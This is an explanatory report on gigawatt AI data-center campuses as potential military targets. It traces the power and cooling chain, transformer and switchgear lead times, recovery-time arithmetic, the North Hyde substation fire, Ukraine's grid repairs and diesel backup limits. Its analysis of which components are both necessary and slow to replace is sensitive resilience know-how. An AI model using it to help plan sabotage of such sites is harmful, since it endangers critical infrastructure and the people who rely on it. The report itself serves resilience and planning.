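# Critical components of gigawatt AI data-center campuses as military targets

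## How a gigawatt AI campus works and what recovery time means

A gigawatt AI campus is a group of buildings that house computer chips for training and running AI models, together with the power and cooling equipment the chips need. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts (MW), about what a million American homes draw. The chips sit in racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall, and the racks stand in chip halls, also called data halls. The support systems are everything outside the racks that keeps them running. Chips need electricity to run and overheat without cooling, so damage to a transformer yard or a cooling plant can stop a hall that is itself undamaged.

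Military writers began giving the subject serious attention in 2026, when data centers became wartime targets. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, describe Iranian strikes on three Amazon Web Services data centers in the Gulf. They expect the largest AI campuses to become strategic targets, open to sabotage and cyberattack as well as missiles. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's earlier *Data Centers at Risk* argues that American computing power depends on transformers and materials that are slow to replace, and that a rival could cut off their supply without a military attack. Both arguments depend on how long a damaged campus would stay down, and that depends on what each piece of equipment does and how soon its owner can replace it.

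### From the transmission line to the chip

Electricity usually reaches a campus at more than 100,000 volts, and the chips run on about one volt. Most of the equipment in between lowers the voltage, and the rest switches between power sources or supplies power during interruptions. NERC's *Data Center Load Modeling Technical Reference* (2026), a draft from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the usual order of this equipment.

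The grid connection consists of the transmission line, its equipment and the legal right to draw power through it. The line ends in a substation, where switchgear (breakers and switches) routes the power and cuts it off when a fault occurs, and step-down transformers lower the voltage to between 13,800 and 34,500 volts. When a substation fails, every hall it feeds loses grid power. Smaller distribution transformers near the halls lower the voltage again, typically to 480 volts in the United States. If one of these fails, a block of racks loses power but the rest of the campus keeps running.

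Backup equipment connects at this level. An automatic transfer switch connects a block of load either to the grid or to generators, which usually burn diesel. The generators need more than five seconds to start, but under its design standard, computing hardware only has to survive a deep voltage drop for 20 milliseconds. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), made up of batteries and their electronics, supplies power until the generators start and can typically carry the full load for several minutes. If the generators fail, the racks keep running as long as grid power lasts. If a transfer switch fails, its block may be cut off from the generators even if they are working. A failed UPS can pass grid or generator power through a bypass, so the racks keep running but lose their protection against the next interruption.

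Power system designs differ considerably between campuses. *Electromagnetic Transient Modeling of Large Data Centers for Grid-Level Studies* (Ross and Follum, 2026) describes a common layout with large central UPS units of about one megawatt each, so a gigawatt campus would need roughly a thousand, and a newer layout that moves the batteries into the racks. NERC notes that some AI training sites have no backup for a significant part of their load, and at such a site a grid outage stops the computing. Other campuses have on-site turbines, engines or fuel cells that supply them in normal operation, alone or alongside the grid.

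Inside the hall, a distribution unit feeds a busway, a run of conductor bars above or beside the racks. According to *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026), a shelf of power supplies in each rack then converts alternating current to direct current at 48 volts, converters on each tray lower the voltage, and regulators right beside the chip lower it a final time. A busway fault can take out a row of racks, a failed shelf can take out all or part of one rack, and a failed regulator can take out a single chip or tray. Because the path branches at each step, equipment closer to the chips serves fewer of them and has more identical copies nearby.

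Some of the electricity is lost before it reaches the chips. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the losses at 2–3 percent in distribution, 2–4 percent in the UPS, 4–6 percent in the rack power supplies and 8–12 percent in the regulators. Compounded, these losses leave 77–85 percent for the chips.

Designers are moving to 800 volts of direct current because the one-megawatt racks that manufacturers now plan would each need about 20,000 amperes at 48 volts. A later step would replace conventional transformers with solid-state ones built from power electronics, though Lee and colleagues think these must become more reliable before they can fully replace conventional ones. For now, a damaged campus would have to restore its chain of conventional transformers, switchgear and batteries.

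### From the chip to the outside air

Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack draws 190 to 230 kilowatts, compared with roughly 10 in an ordinary data center, and moving air cannot carry that much heat out of so small a space. In *Estimating data center water use*, Masanet (2026) recommends following the heat to understand the cooling plant. The heat passes through as many as three loops of fluid.

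In the first loop, pumps push coolant through metal plates fixed to the chips. The warmed coolant flows to a coolant distribution unit, a heat exchanger that transfers the heat to the second loop's water without mixing the two liquids. When one of these units fails, the racks on its loop must stop. The second loop carries the heat out of the hall, normally to a chiller, a refrigeration machine that cools the water and sends it back. In the third loop, water carries heat from the hot side of the chiller to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and the heat passes into the air. The chiller can't shed its heat without the tower, so losing either one stops the cooling for every hall that depends on them. An air-cooled chiller needs no third loop because it blows outside air over its own coils.

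Some campuses can run without chillers for much of the year. Masanet calculates that if the chips tolerate coolant at 45°C, a dry cooler (in effect a large radiator with fans) can provide enough cooling in outside air as warm as 40°C. Such a campus might lose a chiller in January without disrupting its operation.

Pumps, fans and compressors run on electricity, so a power failure soon becomes a cooling failure too. Cooling can also fail while the computers still have full power, because most data centers feed the two through separate distribution systems. According to Ross and Follum, AI sites increasingly put their cooling equipment behind a UPS as well, because dense racks leave little time to react and the hardware is expensive.

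### Scale and cost

The research group Epoch AI, which tracks construction through satellite images and permits, covered 99 AI data centers at the end of November 2026. Together they had 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the capacity for computing hardware alone. Cooling and electrical losses add 20 to 50 percent, for a total of 20.4 gigawatts. Only two sites exceeded a gigawatt of IT power: Colossus 2, at 1,246 MW, and the campus Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, at 1,037 MW. A third site has 824 MW of IT power, which comes to about a gigawatt or more with overhead included. "Gigawatt campus" can therefore mean a site with a gigawatt of IT power or a smaller one that reaches a gigawatt only in total power.

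These figures are outside estimates. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that four in five of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Despite this uncertainty, sites are clearly getting larger. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the largest campus on the group's list should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* that OpenAI leased a planned 10-gigawatt campus in August 2026.

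A gigawatt AI campus has no standard number of buildings. Epoch AI counts buildings as a single data center if they are within about 10 kilometres of each other and share an owner or operator. The developer of one Texas project cut its plan from seven buildings to as few as three or four, according to Epoch's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

Most of the money goes into the racks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for electrical and cooling equipment, buildings, labour and land. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives a rougher 2026 figure for Nvidia's newest hardware of about 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, or $32 billion. In both estimates, the hardware is a little over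 two thirds of the total.

Individual support systems are cheap by comparison. The brokerage Bernstein, cited in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, estimates that generators and turbines make up about 6 percent of the total cost, transformers 5 percent, UPS equipment 4 percent and cooling 4 percent. All the transformers on a campus would then cost perhaps $2 billion, and the chips that depend on them about fifteen times as much.

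A stopped campus also costs its owner around $20 million a day, because it saves little besides its power bill. Epoch AI models the yearly cost of owning and running a gigawatt site at $8.5 billion, with the price of chips and buildings spread over their working lives. Electricity accounts for only about $0.6 billion of that, based on the model's inputs.

### Recovery time

Recovery time runs from the moment of damage until a stated share of computing capacity works again. It has five components:

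- making the site safe, which includes putting out fires, isolating live circuits and clearing spilled fuel or coolant
- assessing the damage, since hidden faults matter as much as visible ones
- obtaining parts, whether from a store, from another site or from a factory
- installing them
- testing, first each part alone and then the system under load

For a single damaged part the five add up. With several damaged parts they do not, because crews can install one while a factory is still building another. Only the first two stages hold everyone up. After that each part follows its own course, and full capacity returns when the last necessary part is ready:

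**recovery time = making safe + assessment + the longest (obtaining + installing + testing) among the necessary parts**

The formula assumes there are enough crews to do all the work in parallel. It also assumes that lead times, the waits between order and delivery, are the same as before the damage, but they might lengthen if several campuses ordered the same machine at once.

The slowest part also sets the schedule for new construction. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives 18 to 36 months as the usual time to build a data center and 5 to 10 years for the grid work. Some finished buildings therefore have no power yet, and finishing them faster would not have helped their owners.

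In an invented campus of ten equal halls, three parts, A, B and C, are damaged beyond repair. Their lead times are 2, 9 and 18 months. Making the site safe and assessing it takes one month, and installing and testing each part takes two. Because the waits and the work overlap, A is ready in month 5, B in month 12 and C in month 21, whereas adding up all the waits and work would give 36 months.

How much of the campus can run during repairs depends on how the parts connect. If every hall needs all three parts, nothing runs until month 21. If A serves two halls, B serves four and C serves the other four, capacity returns in steps, to 20 percent, then 60, then 100. If the owner had kept a spare for C on site and it was undamaged, C would be ready in month 3, and full recovery would then depend on B.

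| Layout | Spare for C? | First capacity | At least half | Full capacity | Computing lost, in months of full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | No | Month 21 | Month 21 | Month 21 | 21 |
| One chain | Yes | Month 12 | Month 12 | Month 12 | 12 |
| Separate halls | No | Month 5 (20%) | Month 12 (60%) | Month 21 | 14.2 |
| Separate halls | Yes | Month 3 (40%) | Month 5 (60%) | Month 12 | 7 |

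The spare removes an 18-month wait but brings full recovery forward by only nine months, because recovery then depends on the next slowest part. A spare for A would not have changed the date of full recovery. The table also shows that a recovery time means little without the share of capacity it refers to. With separate halls and a spare, the same campus recovers in five months or twelve, depending on the share being measured.

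A campus is still useful when only part of it is running. Epoch AI points out that a campus can split its chips among many jobs and users instead of using them all for a single training run. Owners already operate partial campuses during construction, opening the first halls long before the last are ready.

Some whole campuses have been built in less than the 21 months a repair can take. Epoch AI found that the sites it tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total power. Repairs can take longer because a builder can order equipment with long lead times well before it is needed on site, while an owner without spares orders it only after the damage.

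### Disabling, destroying and what a campus cannot do without

A campus is disabled if it stops running but its chips survive, and destroyed if the chips are lost too. On Epoch's figures, losing the chips adds about $30 billion in losses per gigawatt of server power. The owner of a disabled campus needs equipment such as transformers or chillers, and can use the surviving chips as soon as that equipment is in service. The owner of a destroyed campus must also buy new chips, competing with other buyers.

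A disabled campus can still be out of service for a long time, and the longer the outage lasts, the less it differs from destruction, because AI chips quickly become outdated as newer ones outperform them. Epoch AI tests its cost model with hardware lifetimes of three to seven years. An 18-month outage would use up half of the shorter lifetime and about a fifth of the longer one, even if no chips were damaged.

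Losing a part can keep a campus down for long only if the part is both slow to replace and necessary. Discussions of these campuses as targets often confuse the two properties. A transformer may take years to obtain, but losing it doesn't reduce computing if a second one can carry the whole load. Losing a coolant pump stops the racks on its loop at once, but a supplier may be able to deliver a new one within days.

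How much a campus needs a component also depends on circumstances, which lead times alone do not capture. A chiller that a campus can spare in winter may be indispensable in summer. Diesel generators sit idle nearly all the time but become essential when the grid connection fails. If a transformer is lost and a spare takes over, the campus still runs at full capacity, but it now depends on the spare and cannot quickly replace it.

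## Substations, transformers and the grid connection

A grid operator that loses a large step-down transformer usually has other ways to restore power while a factory builds a new one, even though the transformer has a reputation as the part that would keep a damaged campus dark the longest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Unnoticed Component That Could Cripple America’s Grid* puts the time to make and deliver a new transformer at two to five years, and some buyers do wait that long in 2026.

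### How a step-down transformer works

A transformer has two coils of copper wire, called windings, around a shared iron core. Alternating current in the first winding creates a magnetic field in the core that keeps reversing direction, and this changing field produces a voltage in the second winding. The two voltages have the same ratio as the numbers of turns in the windings:

**V₂ / V₁ = N₂ / N₁**

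A transformer that steps 230,000 volts down to 34,500 has 15 turns in its second winding for every 100 in its first. It loses almost no power, so the current rises as the voltage falls. At 300 megawatts, it draws about 750 amperes on each of its three high-voltage conductors and delivers about 5,000 on each of the low-voltage ones.

The windings and core sit in a steel tank full of oil. The oil insulates the windings and carries their heat to a radiator, according to the *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) from NESO, Britain's electricity system operator. A 300-megawatt unit that loses only half a percent of its power gives off 1.5 megawatts of heat. The conductors enter and leave the tank through insulated fittings called bushings.

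Engineers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which for a data center are close to megawatts. A gigawatt campus needs several large transformers. For example, a campus using 250-MVA units would need four to carry its full load and might install five.

### Why large units take so long to make

Manufacturers build an average of about 1.3 units of each large transformer design, according to *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, a US Department of Energy presentation (Pereira, 2026). Each order specifies its own voltages, capacity, electrical characteristics and dimensions, so manufacturers redo the engineering for nearly every customer and have little reason to build units for stock.

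A transformer needs grain-oriented electrical steel for its core and copper for its windings. Mills roll the steel so that its crystals line up and magnetise easily in one direction. Only one American mill makes it, according to Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*. Yao and Dvorkin (2026), in the Johns Hopkins University study *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, calculated how much metal each kind of equipment contains per thousand MVA of capacity. Conventional transformers contain 1,030 tons of steel and 66 of copper, while the smaller transformers that serve data centers contain 446 tons of steel and 280 of copper. A gigawatt campus needs both kinds, or about 1,500 tons of steel and 350 of copper before it adds any spare capacity.

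Workers then wind and insulate the coils, assemble them on the core, dry out the insulation and fill the tank with oil. Before shipping, the factory tests the transformer at voltages well above normal, including pulses that imitate lightning. A unit that fails goes back for rework. Parts bought from other suppliers can also delay production. *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026) reports two-year waits for bushings alone.

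American buyers also depend heavily on foreign factories for transformers. The energy research group RMI estimates that domestic production met 20 percent of US demand for large power transformers in 2025 and about half of demand for distribution transformers.

Large transformers are difficult to deliver. Fortune's *America's grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026) compares the largest units to a two-storey house in size and a fully loaded Boeing 747 in weight. Hauliers need special railcars or many-axled trailers, and a route with bridges that can take the load. Crews usually remove the oil, bushings and radiators for the journey, then refit and test everything on site.

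### Waits and prices since 2020

Buyers of large power transformers typically waited 7 to 14 months before the pandemic, according to *24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026). The average wait rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy cited in *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024) by NIAC, a council that advises the US president on infrastructure. Staff at one American factory told the council that new orders would take five years.

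POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* has the most detailed later figures on lead times, from Wood Mackenzie's survey for the second quarter of 2025. Lead times averaged 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up units. Step-up units raise the voltage from power plants, so they matter to campuses with on-site generation.

Lead-time estimates from 2026 vary more. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. PwC analysts cited by pv magazine (2026) give up to four years for high-capacity units. These figures are compatible because Rystad's are minimums and PwC's is a maximum. Two to two and a half years is a reasonable central estimate for a campus's main transformers, but the actual wait could be much shorter or longer.

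The average wait for smaller distribution transformers peaked at more than 100 weeks in 2023 but had fallen to 30 by the second quarter of 2025, according to EEPower. Older figures are still cited. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* traces a widely repeated claim, that waits have quadrupled to two years, to a February 2024 report on distribution units. Yao and Dvorkin and Tuddenham use nearly the same numbers for transformers in general. Two years is still plausible for a large transformer, but it greatly overstates the average wait for the smaller ones near the data halls.

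| Equipment | Earlier wait | Average wait, mid-2025 | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | 7–14 months before the pandemic | 128 weeks | 77% since 2019 |
| Distribution transformers | Over 100 weeks at the 2023 peak | 30 weeks | Up to 95% since 2019, depending on class |
| Switchgear | No comparable figure | 44 weeks | 50% since 2021 (medium-voltage) |
| Circuit breakers | No comparable figure | No separate figure | 47% since 2021 |

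The figures for price rises come from Wood Mackenzie, as reported by POWER Magazine. Official data show a smaller increase. The Congressional Research Service puts it at roughly 40 percent after inflation for both kinds of transformer between 2020 and 2024. The 44-week average for switchgear does not distinguish between the high-voltage breakers in a substation yard and the metal cabinets closer to the halls. POWER Magazine describes high-voltage switchgear as scarce, so the yard equipment may well take longer.

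Yao and Dvorkin project that if demand grows rapidly, the United States will lack about 28.5 percent of the transformers, converters and related equipment it needs by 2030, with copper running short first, from 2027. For transformers alone, Tuddenham reports that the study projects a shortfall of almost 15 percent under high demand, and about 25 percent if a trade disruption also cuts off materials. Under modest growth, supply meets demand. Manufacturers keep their production data private, so the study infers equipment supply from the supply of metals.

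That method may miss some of the new factory capacity. Rystad Energy expects nearly 200,000 MVA of new capacity worldwide in 2026. Hitachi is adding a Mississippi plant for units of 10 to 160 MVA (Walton, 2026, *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers*). A campus could draw all its power through seven 160 MVA units and so avoid the longest queues.

Some sellers deny that there is a shortage. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told POWER Magazine that he could deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the drawings. He thinks utilities wait longer because their procurement rules exclude unfamiliar suppliers. Tarver profits from these sales, and the magazine found the claim hard to verify, but 12 to 14 months is close to Rystad's minimum for most units.

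An AI company may also wait less than the average buyer because it can pay more. Yury Dvorkin, one of the two Johns Hopkins researchers, told Newsweek that utilities must outbid data center developers who pay extra for speed (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*). Developers also buy factory slots in advance. *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* (Kitco, 2026) describes a $312 million contract, signed in November 2025, for 525,000-volt transformers to serve one new American data center. Deliveries run from 2027 to 2029, so the first units could arrive little more than a year after the order and the last about four years after.

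### What shortens the wait

The simplest remedy is to keep a spare transformer. *Electricity Grid* (2023), a review by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that some utilities keep none because large transformers cost so much to buy and move. An AI campus has a stronger reason to keep one. Ukraine's foreign donors have recently paid between $4 million and $7 million for each large transformer, while a stopped gigawatt campus costs its owner around $20 million a day, so a spare pays for itself if it prevents half a day's outage.

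A spare transformer must also match the position it fills in voltages, capacity and less obvious properties such as impedance, which determines how transformers connected in parallel share the load. An old utility network with many designs needs many different spares, but a new campus can order identical units for its whole site, so that one spare can replace any of them.

Utilities can also pool their reserves, and GAO notes that the Department of Energy has considered how to bring more small utilities into sharing arrangements. A shared reserve costs each member less than a private one, but it works best when failures are rare and unrelated. If several members lose transformers in the same week, some will have to wait. According to Pereira, the department is also funding nine projects on more adaptable transformer designs with just over $20 million. Some would let one transformer serve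 in several kinds of position.

Mobile transformers travel on trailers and can be in service within days. Road weight limits keep most of them to tens of MVA, so one would carry only a few percent of a gigawatt campus's load, enough for lighting, controls and some cooling, or for a single hall.

A company with several campuses has another source of replacements, because at any time some of its transformers are on their way to sites not yet ready for them. It could divert one to the damaged campus and accept a delay at the new site. This works only if the designs match, which again favours owners who use one design everywhere.

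Repair can be much faster than replacement if the windings and core survive, because bushings, radiators and control cabinets can be detached from the tank and replaced separately. Damaged windings usually have to be repaired at a factory or specialist workshop.

A campus can also keep running on its remaining transformers. If the hypothetical campus with five 250-MVA units loses one, the other four can still carry the full gigawatt. If it loses two, the other three can carry 750 megawatts, and the owner has to shut down a quarter of the load. Operators can get a little more from the remaining units through dynamic rating, which sets their limits from measured temperatures and weather instead of a fixed rating. Yao and Dvorkin tested dynamic rating as a remedy for the national transformer shortage and found that it brought only partial relief.

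### The North Hyde fire

On the night of 20 March 2025, a transformer caught fire at North Hyde, a substation in west London that steps electricity down from 275,000 to 66,000 volts. The cause was most likely moisture in a bushing, and the police found nothing suspicious. NESO's review gives an almost minute-by-minute account of the outage.

The substation had three large transformers, two in use and one on standby. When the first failed at 23:21, the standby unit took over automatically and no customer lost power. At 23:49 fire damage tripped the second transformer, and the standby unit also shut off because both were on the same circuit. The outage cut power to 71,655 customers and part of Heathrow Airport, and the airport closed.

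Most customers got their power back long before anyone repaired a transformer. The local network company began switching them to neighbouring substations and had reconnected about 42,000 within an hour. By 04:00 the connecting cables could carry no more, and 4,868 households were still without power. Just before 10:00 engineers brought in a stronger supply from another substation, and by 12:24 all but two of the company's own 66,919 customers were back. The standby transformer had survived and returned to service about 26 and a half hours after the blackout began. Making the site safe caused part of that delay. Firefighters could not enter until 06:00, after engineers had confirmed that the equipment was electrically dead, and they did not finish for almost six days.

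Three large data centers lost their supply from North Hyde and ran on backup generators. The network company asked them to stay disconnected, or to draw no more than one megawatt each, until the standby transformer was live again, about 25 hours after the supply failed. They stayed on their generators until they were satisfied that the grid could meet their full demand. A data center may therefore be among the last customers to get grid power back in an emergency, because it uses as much power as thousands of homes and has its own generators.

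The North Hyde outage also disconnected only 96 MVA of demand, less than a tenth of what a gigawatt campus draws. Even at that scale, the neighbouring cables reached capacity before they could supply every household. A gigawatt campus can therefore count on rerouting only if it already has a second connection with enough capacity.

A second connection is not always enough. Heathrow had three supply points and lost only one, but its internal network needed manual switching to move the load to the others. Power returned to all the terminals by 10:56, about eleven hours after the failure.

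Repairing the substation itself took longer. As of June 2025, its owner, National Grid, planned to return the less damaged transformer to service that summer and replace the burnt one by early 2026. The repair would therefore take a few months and the replacement about a year. A year is less than half the average wait for a newly ordered transformer in the United States, which suggests that National Grid already had a unit in stock or on order, or had reserved a place in a factory's schedule.

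### Ukraine's replacements

The North Hyde substation lost two transformers in peacetime. Russia has attacked Ukraine's grid repeatedly since 2022, and Ukraine has had to replace equipment while the attacks continue, largely from foreign donations and government stockpiles.

The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) counted 4,736 donated units of equipment, including transformers, generators and boilers, between January and 7 September 2026, and expected another 266 transformers. Estonia has given more than 140 transformers, according to Ukrinform's *Estonia sends over 140 transformers, 300 units of energy equipment to Ukraine*. The ministry keeps donated equipment at emergency hubs and sends it out as needed. In August 2026, for example, it sent power transformers from North Macedonia to companies in the Kharkiv and Zaporizhzhia regions (Ministry of Energy of Ukraine, 2026).

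The largest transformers reach Ukraine a few at a time. Many are autotransformers, which are lighter for their capacity because the two voltages share part of a single winding. Japan provided three, worth more than $20 million in total, which arrived in late 2025, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Japan hands over 3 autotransformers worth more than $20 million to Ukrenergo* (2026). Interfax-Ukraine's *USA transfers two powerful autotransformers to Ukraine* reports two more from the United States. Transformer Technology's *Ukraine Receives $4.3 Million Transformer to Support Grid Restoration* (2026) describes a single unit that cost $4.3 million and arrived in May 2026. It weighed 150 tonnes, according to The Public's *Ukraine has received a 150-tonne transformer worth $4.3 million from international partners*, which also quotes the head of the Ukrainian grid operator on how long such transformers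 take to manufacture.

Donors to Ukraine can often find small transformers in existing stocks, but they usually have to order large ones from a factory, partly because much of Ukraine's high-voltage network runs at 330,000 and 750,000 volts, while most of the European Union uses 400,000 and 220,000. There are exceptions. Ukrinform's *Transformer delivered to Ukraine from German thermal power plant* reports that a power plant in Karlsruhe gave Ukraine one of its own transformers.

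Totals such as 4,736 are of little use to a campus owner because a street transformer and a 150-tonne autotransformer each count as one unit. Ukraine's experience shows that a country with stockpiles and outside help can restore power repeatedly under attack, but it gives much less reason to expect that a campus owner could get a dozen matching large transformers on short notice.

### New connections and rebuilt ones

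A new data center usually needs 5 to 10 years of grid work, far longer than the wait for a transformer, because equipment is only part of the job. The developer applies to the utility for a specific amount of power at a specific site. The utility then studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load, both in normal operation and after a fault. Each new load changes the results for applicants further back in the queue. If the network is too weak, someone has to finance new lines, acquire land, obtain permits and build, and local opposition can add years.

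A campus that has lost its substation has already been through the grid connection process. The network around it was built or strengthened to serve its load, and the earlier studies still apply if the owner restores the same capacity at the same point. Losing the transformers does not end the agreement with the utility. Britain's standard connection terms, quoted in NESO's review, treat the right to be connected as separate from the right to have power flowing through the connection, so a customer whose supply fails still has the right to be connected.

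Heathrow's experience fits this distinction. During the outage, the airport asked about running its private network in parallel with the public one, which it did not normally do. The network company replied that this would first need power system studies, but the airport's established supply was available again that same morning.

Connection agreements differ between countries and utilities. An owner who wants more power than before, or a connection at a different place, may have to apply again. Rebuilding to newer safety standards does not necessarily require a new application. National Grid, for example, planned to put its new transformer in a different part of the North Hyde site to leave more distance between the units, while the substation kept its place in the network. For most rebuilds, the length of the outage would depend on equipment and construction, and the 5-to-10-year figure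 would not apply.

### Are transformers the hardest part to replace?

Of the power equipment outside the halls that nearly every campus needs, large transformers have the longest average wait for delivery. They also have the fewest substitutes, because factories rarely build the same design twice. These constraints matter if a campus loses a transformer it cannot run without and has no spare.

A spare main transformer can shorten recovery, but the campus must still wait for any other equipment it needs. Suppose a campus loses a main transformer, a set of switchgear and several distribution transformers, all beyond repair and all necessary. At the average lead times for mid-2025, replacements would take about 29, 10 and 7 months to arrive, respectively. With the same three months of other work as in the earlier example, full recovery would take 32 months. A spare main transformer would cut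 that to 13 months, and recovery would then depend on the switchgear. If the owner also had spare switchgear, recovery would take 10 months and depend on the distribution transformers, the cheapest and most ordinary of the three.

Switchgear gets less public attention than transformers, but a campus cannot safely connect a new transformer without it. An owner who keeps only a spare transformer can therefore still face a year without full power.

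The number of units lost matters as much as their type. One spare can replace one failed transformer, and a shared reserve can replace a few. An owner who loses every main transformer on a site would have to order most of the replacements from a factory, and could wait longer than the 2025 and 2026 averages, because hardly anyone was replacing a whole substation at once in those years.

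## Backup generators, batteries and on-site power plants

A campus with full backup can run for hours or days after losing its substation, but new main transformers usually take two years or more to arrive. Backup equipment therefore covers short outages and gives operators time to shut down properly in long ones. Some campuses generate their own power year-round and so depend less on the substation, but a large gas turbine ordered in 2026 takes even longer to arrive than a transformer.

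### The first minutes after a power failure

When the grid fails, the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) responds first. In the most common design, called double conversion, power always flows through the UPS electronics, so the supply continues without a gap. Some operators save energy by letting power bypass the electronics, and the UPS then takes over within a few milliseconds of detecting a fault, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026). Batteries inside the racks last only tens of seconds, far less than those in a central UPS.

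*Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) gives the starting time for generators as a few seconds, while *Enhancing Data Center Low-Voltage Ride-Through* (2025) gives several minutes. Both may be right, because starting an engine is only the first step. Generators that share a load must synchronize, which means controllers match their voltage, frequency and timing before breakers connect them. The controllers then add the load in blocks, because an engine slows down if it picks up too much at once.

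Sites with rack batteries have little time to start their generators. If the batteries last 30 seconds and the generators need two minutes, the racks shut down unless another source supplies them. Mughees and colleagues describe one solution, in which the UPS covers the first moments and a large central battery supports the campus while the generators start.

Data centers often switch to backup power while the grid is still working, because UPS controls also react to brief voltage dips. On 22 July 2026, a fault on a single transmission line caused numerous data centers in Northern Virginia to switch over, and roughly 3,000 MW of demand left the grid almost at once. Henry's *Large Load Risk* treats the event as a danger to the grid, whose frequency jumped. The event also shows that data centers do switch to backup at a scale of several gigawatts, but it gives little indication of how long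 they could have run on it.

Once the generators have taken over, a data center typically has to run them for 20 to 30 minutes before it can reconnect to the grid, even if power returns sooner. If the grid stays down, operators order more fuel and stop less urgent work to conserve their supply. Eventually they shut the halls down in stages. Running jobs save their state, then the racks power down while pumps keep coolant moving until the hardware has cooled. Storage shuts down late because the jobs save to it. This shutdown might take an hour or so, and it makes a clean restart much more likely than a sudden stop would.

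### How long the diesel lasts

A gigawatt campus would need 334 generators of 3 MW each to carry its full load, before any spares. One spare for every ten would bring the total to about 368. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre for each kilowatt-hour it produces, so the whole campus would use:

**1,000,000 kW × 0.25 litres per kWh = 250,000 litres an hour, or 6 million litres a day**

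The campus needs about 6 million litres of diesel a day, which is about 1 percent of all the diesel and heating oil the United States burns. If a road tanker holds 30,000 litres, that takes 200 deliveries a day, or about one every seven minutes around the clock.

| Length of outage | Diesel for 1 GW | Tanker loads |
|---|---|---|
| 25 hours, about the wait for the data centers at North Hyde | 6.25 million litres | 210 |
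| One week | 42 million litres | 1,400 |
| 30 days | 180 million litres | 6,000 |
| 128 weeks, the average wait for a large transformer | 5.4 billion litres | 179,000 |

Data centers commonly store enough diesel for 12 to 48 hours, or 3 to 12 million litres for a gigawatt campus. An outage as long as the one at North Hyde falls within that range of hours, but a much longer one would require fuel deliveries.

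The price of fuel wouldn't necessarily stop an owner from continuing to run the generators. At an assumed dollar a litre, the diesel would cost $6 million a day, while a shutdown would cost about $20 million a day. Delivery and maintenance are harder problems. Hospitals, water companies and other data centers may all want diesel during the same outage. Large diesel engines also typically need an oil change every 250 to 500 hours, so crews on a campus running 334 of them around the clock would have to service 16 to 32 a day.

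Air-quality permits usually limit running hours too, though a government can relax them in an emergency and may even want the generators to run. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centers to use their backup generators to leave more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

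Diesel lasts much longer when the generators carry only part of the campus's load. Two days' supply at full load would last 20 days at a tenth of the load, which is enough to run controls, storage and a few halls. If the hypothetical campus with five 250-MVA transformers lost two of them, its generators would only have to supply the missing 250 megawatts, which would take 50 tankers of diesel a day. An owner might manage this for a few weeks while a spare transformer came from another site, but probably not for as long as a factory would take to deliver a new one.

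### Why some training sites have less backup

A cloud data center runs websites, payments and other services that fail as soon as the power does. A training run can stop and resume. The training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and of everything else it needs to continue from that point. After an interruption, the run repeats only the work done since the last checkpoint:

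**computing time lost = length of outage + time since last checkpoint + time to restart**

If the software saves a checkpoint every hour and needs an hour to restart, a one-minute power failure wastes an hour and a half of computing on average. At $20 million a day, the lost time is worth about $1.25 million.

Full backup costs far more. Applying Bernstein's percentages to a $44 billion campus gives about $2.6 billion for generators and turbines and $1.8 billion for UPS equipment. Together, this equipment would have to prevent about 220 days of stoppage to pay for itself. Some of the money buys turbines that run all year, so the cost of backup alone is lower, but even a quarter of the total equals the cost of eight weeks of stoppage. A grid supply that is available 99.9 percent of the time fails for less than nine hours a year.

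Industry guidance partly reflects this reasoning. Meier, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Large Loads*, a report for the nonprofit Energy Systems Integration Group, list backup power as a normal feature of AI data centers but consider a UPS unnecessary where the operator uses checkpoints. They add that sites that mix AI with traditional computing may still install one.

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a design that omits on-site generation, UPS systems and duplicate power feeds for the company's AI chips and relies instead on a location with a very reliable grid. Microsoft expects this to provide 99.99 percent availability, which allows 53 minutes of downtime a year, at the usual cost of 99.9 percent. The design still includes energy storage to smooth the power swings that large computing jobs cause.

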